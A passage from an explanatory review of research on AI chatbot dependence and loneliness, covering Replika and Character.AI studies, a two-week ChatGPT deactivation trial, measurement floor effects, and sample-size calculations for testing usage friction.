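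Four weeks after the study ended, 22 percent of the Replika group said they had kept talking to it at some point, while 62 percent of the other group said they had kept playing the word games. So three weeks of regular use did not turn most people into companion users, and by this measure Replika was less habit-forming than the word games.

Continued use is a poor measure of dependence, though. Plenty of people do a crossword every morning and wouldn't be upset to miss one. Six of the 65 people in the Replika group who answered the follow-up were still using the chatbot, and any of them could have been dependent without changing the average much.

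The trial was also too small to rule out a rare harm. If one in a hundred new users became dependent, a group of 65 would have about an even chance of having no dependent users. The participants had also joined a paid study rather than looked for a companion themselves. People who download Replika after a bereavement may react very differently.

Guingrich and Graziano compared more and less vulnerable participants, using measures such as loneliness, self-esteem and mental health, and found no significant difference in how much the chatbot affected their social lives. This is mildly reassuring, but the more vulnerable group had only 31 people.

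They also summarise a five-week study by Chandra and colleagues, in which 149 people either used a chatbot for social and emotional conversations or carried on as normal. Those who used it this way became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it. This is a reason to measure attachment and dependence separately, since someone can become fond of a chatbot and still manage well without it.

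Even a clear result from trials like these would not settle what happens when people cut down. A habit that took a year to form may not disappear after a month of restriction, and people who drifted away from friends during that year can't restore those friendships just by using a chatbot less.

### A year on Character.AI

Established users are closer to the people friction is supposed to help. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again after about a year. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so at the follow-up. They also used chatbots more for companionship and confided in them more than less intensive users did, even after the researchers accounted for how much each person had done both at the start.

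Friction may work better as prevention than as treatment. If heavy use gradually turns into companionship, slowing someone down in the first month might stop an attachment from forming. But people who were always going to want a companion may have used the app heavily from the beginning.

People who kept using chatbots heavily had slightly lower well-being at the second survey, and the difference was mostly associated with spending less time with people in person. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as *social displacement*, in which time with the chatbot replaces time with people. The estimated effects were small, and the part linked to in-person contact was about 0.02 standard deviations of well-being.

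The surveys cannot easily establish that chatbot use displaced in-person contact, because the researchers measured that contact only in the second survey, alongside current chatbot use and well-being. Someone whose friends moved away during the year would have less company, might use Character.AI more and would probably feel worse. Their answers would look the same as those of someone whose chatbot use had displaced time with friends.

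The study also lost 63 percent of its participants, mostly because they had left the platform where they were recruited. Heavier users were less likely to return. The researchers used a statistical correction for this, but it can't account for reasons for dropping out that the first survey didn't measure. If the most dependent users left for such reasons, the study would have missed the people most relevant to this question.

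Of those who did return, 108 had stopped using chatbots. Comparing them with those who kept using chatbots would not show what happens when a company or legislature makes people cut down, because people who quit by choice may already have been recovering or may have found a partner. The main results were similar without the 108, so those results don't depend on quitters having done better.

### Two weeks without AI assistants

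The strongest test so far ran from May to July 2026. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, with the one-day group as the control. The design resembles earlier deactivation experiments on Facebook and Instagram. Because both groups gave up AI, it was harder for participants to guess which answers the researchers hoped for, although the length of their break might still have let them guess.

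Participants installed a browser extension that blocked 36 addresses belonging to AI services. The extension also checked their ChatGPT accounts for new messages, including any sent from a phone. The researchers would know that someone had used a different assistant on a phone only if that person told them.

The table gives the main differences between the groups, measured in standard deviations. The p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least this large if abstaining had no effect. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

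| Outcome | Two-week group compared with one-day group | p |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.10 | 0.028 |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 | 0.019 |
| Social support | +0.10 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 | 0.053 |
| Loneliness two weeks afterwards | −0.16 | 0.016 |
| Problematic use two weeks afterwards | −0.12 | 0.079 |

A fall of 0.10 standard deviations in loneliness would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 46th percentile. That is a small change, but the participants mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks. Abstaining had no significant effect on their emotional state or general well-being, and they did not work longer hours.

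People's written responses afterwards suggest why they became less lonely. About 8 percent of the responses from the two-week group described asking other people for things they would otherwise have asked an AI for, such as a recipe from a relative. About 19 percent described seeking out more contact in general. But 42 percent described little or no change in their social lives, so the average drop in loneliness probably combines a clear benefit for some people with no benefit for many others.

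Daily surveys support this account. The two-week group reported more social interactions each day than the control group, and the gap widened over the two weeks. In an exploratory analysis, people's social lives after one week partly accounted for their lower loneliness at the end. People plausibly needed a few days to get back into the habit of asking each other things.

### What happened to problematic use

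Loneliness or dependence can change without the other. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, for example, warmer chatbots increased attachment without any detectable change in social health. Zhao and colleagues' most relevant result here is therefore on problematic use, which was 0.12 standard deviations lower in the two-week group, though the difference was not statistically significant.

Abstaining may still have had an effect. Based on the p-value, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about a quarter of a standard deviation to no change, and a larger trial could well find a modest benefit.

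Problematic use fell among people who gave up AI for two weeks, but some of that improvement also occurred in the control group, who gave it up for a day. Without the control group, researchers would have attributed the whole improvement to the two-week break.

The study did not measure emotional dependence, though two weeks without AI would have been an ideal time to ask people how distressed they were at not having it. Their average emotional state didn't get significantly worse, so most of them probably weren't suffering much, but a few attached users could have been miserable without noticeably changing the average.

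The evidence on whether people used AI less afterwards is mixed. Two weeks after the trial, the two-week group reported spending much less time on AI than the control group did. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the groups did not differ significantly in messages, sessions or minutes. People may have overestimated how much they had cut down, or the group with records may have been too small to show a real difference.

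Loneliness was still lower at that point. If use had mostly returned to normal, the lasting benefit would have to come from something other than lower use, perhaps from friendships people had renewed. Two weeks of abstinence might then help by prompting such changes, which a small delay before each chat wouldn't necessarily do.

### Who took part and who dropped out

Zhao and colleagues recruited people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. The second condition probably excluded many of the most dependent users, since someone who panics when a companion goes offline is unlikely to accept two weeks without it for $80.

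Most participants (84 percent) used AI most often for productivity, and a fifth had never used it socially. Relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2 percent of the topics in the collected conversations. The results therefore apply best to general assistants. A person who gives up an AI partner loses a relationship as well as practical help, and could easily become lonelier, at least at first.

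One in five participants dropped out before the end of the two weeks. Unusually, the control group had a lower completion rate (74 percent) than the two-week group (86 percent), which had the harder task. Money may explain the difference, because the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus and the control group less than $6. If the less lonely people in the control group left, the trial would overstate the benefit of abstaining. The researchers got similar estimates after reweighting their results to account for dropout, but reweighting corrects only for differences they had recorded.

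Among people who finished, 81 percent of the two-week group and 92 percent of the control group fully complied. The main analysis kept everyone in their original group whether or not they complied, so it probably slightly understates the effect of complete abstinence.

The loneliness result also calls for caution because the researchers planned the trial to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, three times the 0.10 they found. When a trial is too small to reliably detect the real effect, results tend to reach significance only if chance has inflated them. Repeated surveys made this trial more precise than its size suggests, but a replication might well find an effect smaller than 0.10. OpenAI helped to pay the participants, but it had no part in the design or analysis, and the findings are not favorable to its product.

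When people stopped using AI, those who had held a ChatGPT account for longer saw larger reductions in loneliness, but heavy daily users saw no larger reductions than light users. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over the years, so removing it changes more. The finding about daily use complicates the case for friction such as time limits, which reduce the minutes people spend on AI each day.

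### How large a trial of friction would have to be

Friction normally removes only part of a person's use. If it removed a third, and the effect on loneliness were proportional, loneliness would change by about 0.033 standard deviations (a third of 0.10). Someone in the middle of the population would move by just over one percentile, which they would be very unlikely to notice.

A trial that could reliably detect such a small effect would have to be very large. For a simple comparison of two equal groups, the number of people needed is:

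n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

- n is the number of people in each group.
- d is the expected effect in standard deviations.
- 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 percent threshold for significance.
- 0.84 gives the trial 80 percent *power*, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect if it is real.

| Expected effect | Where it comes from | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | The effect Zhao and colleagues planned for | About 175 |
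| 0.10 | The effect they found for loneliness | About 1,570 |
| 0.033 | Friction that removes a third of use | About 14,400 |
| 0.016 | Friction that removes 16 percent of use | About 61,000 |

The last row uses the reduction from self-set phone limits in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, so a third is probably optimistic. Because n is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, an effect a third as large needs nine times as many people. If a fifth of participants dropped out, as in the ChatGPT trial, researchers would need to recruit about 18,000 per group to end up with 14,400.

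These figures assume that researchers compare people only at the end. If they also measured loneliness at the start and adjusted for it, they would need fewer people, because starting loneliness would explain much of the variation between people. If the two measurements had a correlation of 0.8, for example, the 14,400 would fall by 64 percent to about 5,200. Basing the calculation on the 0.12 difference in problematic use would give about 9,800 people per group without adjustment, though that difference may be due to chance.

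Few university teams could afford a trial of this size, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could run one on a tiny fraction of them.

The assumption of proportionality is doubtful, however, and could overstate or understate the effect. Someone who can't use AI at all has to ask a colleague or work the problem out alone, but someone who only has to wait ten seconds will wait and then ask the chatbot. Friction may also remove mainly the uses people care about least. If people opened the app a third less often, they might skip only idle checks and keep every late-night conversation, in which case the effect on dependence might be close to zero.

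The idle checks could, however, be the harmful part. If they are what keeps a person from talking to her family at dinner, removing them might achieve most of what total abstinence does. Friction can also stay in place for months, while the trial lasted two weeks and its social effects were still growing when it ended.

The result for daily use is also evidence that the benefit wasn't proportional to the minutes people lost. If it had been, those who started with the most minutes should have gained the most, and they didn't. However, people's own estimates of their daily use may have been too rough to reveal a modest relationship.

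A smaller trial would make sense if it focused on people who already say they can't stop using chatbots. The effect might be much larger for them than for an average ChatGPT user, and they are the group that needs help.

### Finding a measure that can register improvement

Even a very large trial would fail if its questionnaire couldn't detect dependence. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, 74 of 290 American chatbot users aged 18 to 25 described themselves as dependent. Yet those 74 disagreed, on average, with the statements on existing dependence scales. Both they and the other participants typically gave the lowest of five possible answers when asked whether they would be unable to bear losing access to chatbots.

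This creates a *floor effect*. A person who starts with the lowest score can't score any lower, even if her situation improves. If most people in a friction trial started there, the average would hardly change, and the researchers might wrongly conclude that friction had failed.

The scales may have measured emotional dependence correctly. Only five of the 74 participants used chatbots for companionship, and many of the others described relying on them for schoolwork or decisions. One felt unable to make a decision without talking to a chatbot first. That person could be badly dependent on a chatbot's help without being emotionally attached to it, and would then rightly score low for emotional dependence. A trial needs to measure the two kinds of dependence separately, and should check beforehand that participants score high enough on each measure to detect a reduction.

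Dependent people typically used chatbots several times a day, while the others typically used them several times a week. Dependent people were also more likely to say that their use had increased a lot. The groups did not differ significantly in how long a single session lasted or how long ago they first used a chatbot.

This suggests that companies looking for signs of dependence should track how often people return and whether that is changing. It also gives some support to adding a delay when someone opens a chatbot, since that directly affects how often they use it. The researchers don't think the result justifies changing the law yet, and they are probably right, because it comes from one survey in which people estimated their own use.

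The link between frequent use and dependence is also partly circular. Participants described frequent, habitual use as part of what dependence means, so people who used chatbots often may have called themselves dependent for that reason. Even if frequent use is a good warning sign of dependence, reducing use may not reduce dependence. Frequent use could be a result of dependence, and someone forced to open the app half as often might want it just as much.

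A more direct test would be to block volunteers from using the product for a day, add friction for several weeks, and then block them for another day. Researchers could check whether the volunteers found the second day easier than a comparison group that was blocked on both days but had no friction in between.

### When the chatbot relieves loneliness

Cutting use could also do harm if the chatbot was helping. In experiments for *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) had people rate their loneliness before and after a conversation. Talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In a separate experiment, a companion reduced loneliness consistently over a week.

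Much of the benefit seemed to come from feeling heard, meaning that people felt the companion had listened with attention and respect. People also underestimated how much a conversation would help. These experiments avoid a weakness of surveys of existing users, who tend to be lonelier than other people to begin with.

Results from longer studies are less consistent. In a study described in PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*, people who talked to Replika were less lonely than a comparison group one, three and five months later. Guingrich and Graziano found no such benefit after three weeks. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, also described by the Association for Psychological Science, students talked to a supportive chatbot, talked to a random fellow student or wrote in a journal. Loneliness fell most among those who talked to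 another student, and it fell no more with the chatbot than with the journal.

These results are compatible if a chatbot makes people feel better for an evening but does little to reduce their existing loneliness. Dunn, who worked on that experiment, compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving but shouldn't replace a proper meal. The comparison works well for people who have human company available. Dunn adds that nobody yet knows whether chatbots help people who are severely lonely.

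Those people would also be most at risk of harm if friction reduced their use. Many of the ChatGPT users in the deactivation trial had relatives, friends and colleagues to turn to when they lost access. Someone who talks to a companion because she has nobody else may spend the evening alone instead. If loneliness drives use, as Folk and Dunn's surveys suggest, a limit that makes her lonelier could also make her want the companion more, even while her recorded minutes fall.

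A trial with such users should therefore measure loneliness soon after a limit begins and again weeks later, and should stop if people are getting worse. It could also compare a limit alone with a limit plus a person to talk to. That person may not have to be a close friend, since the fellow students in Li and colleagues' study were randomly chosen strangers and still did better than a supportive chatbot.
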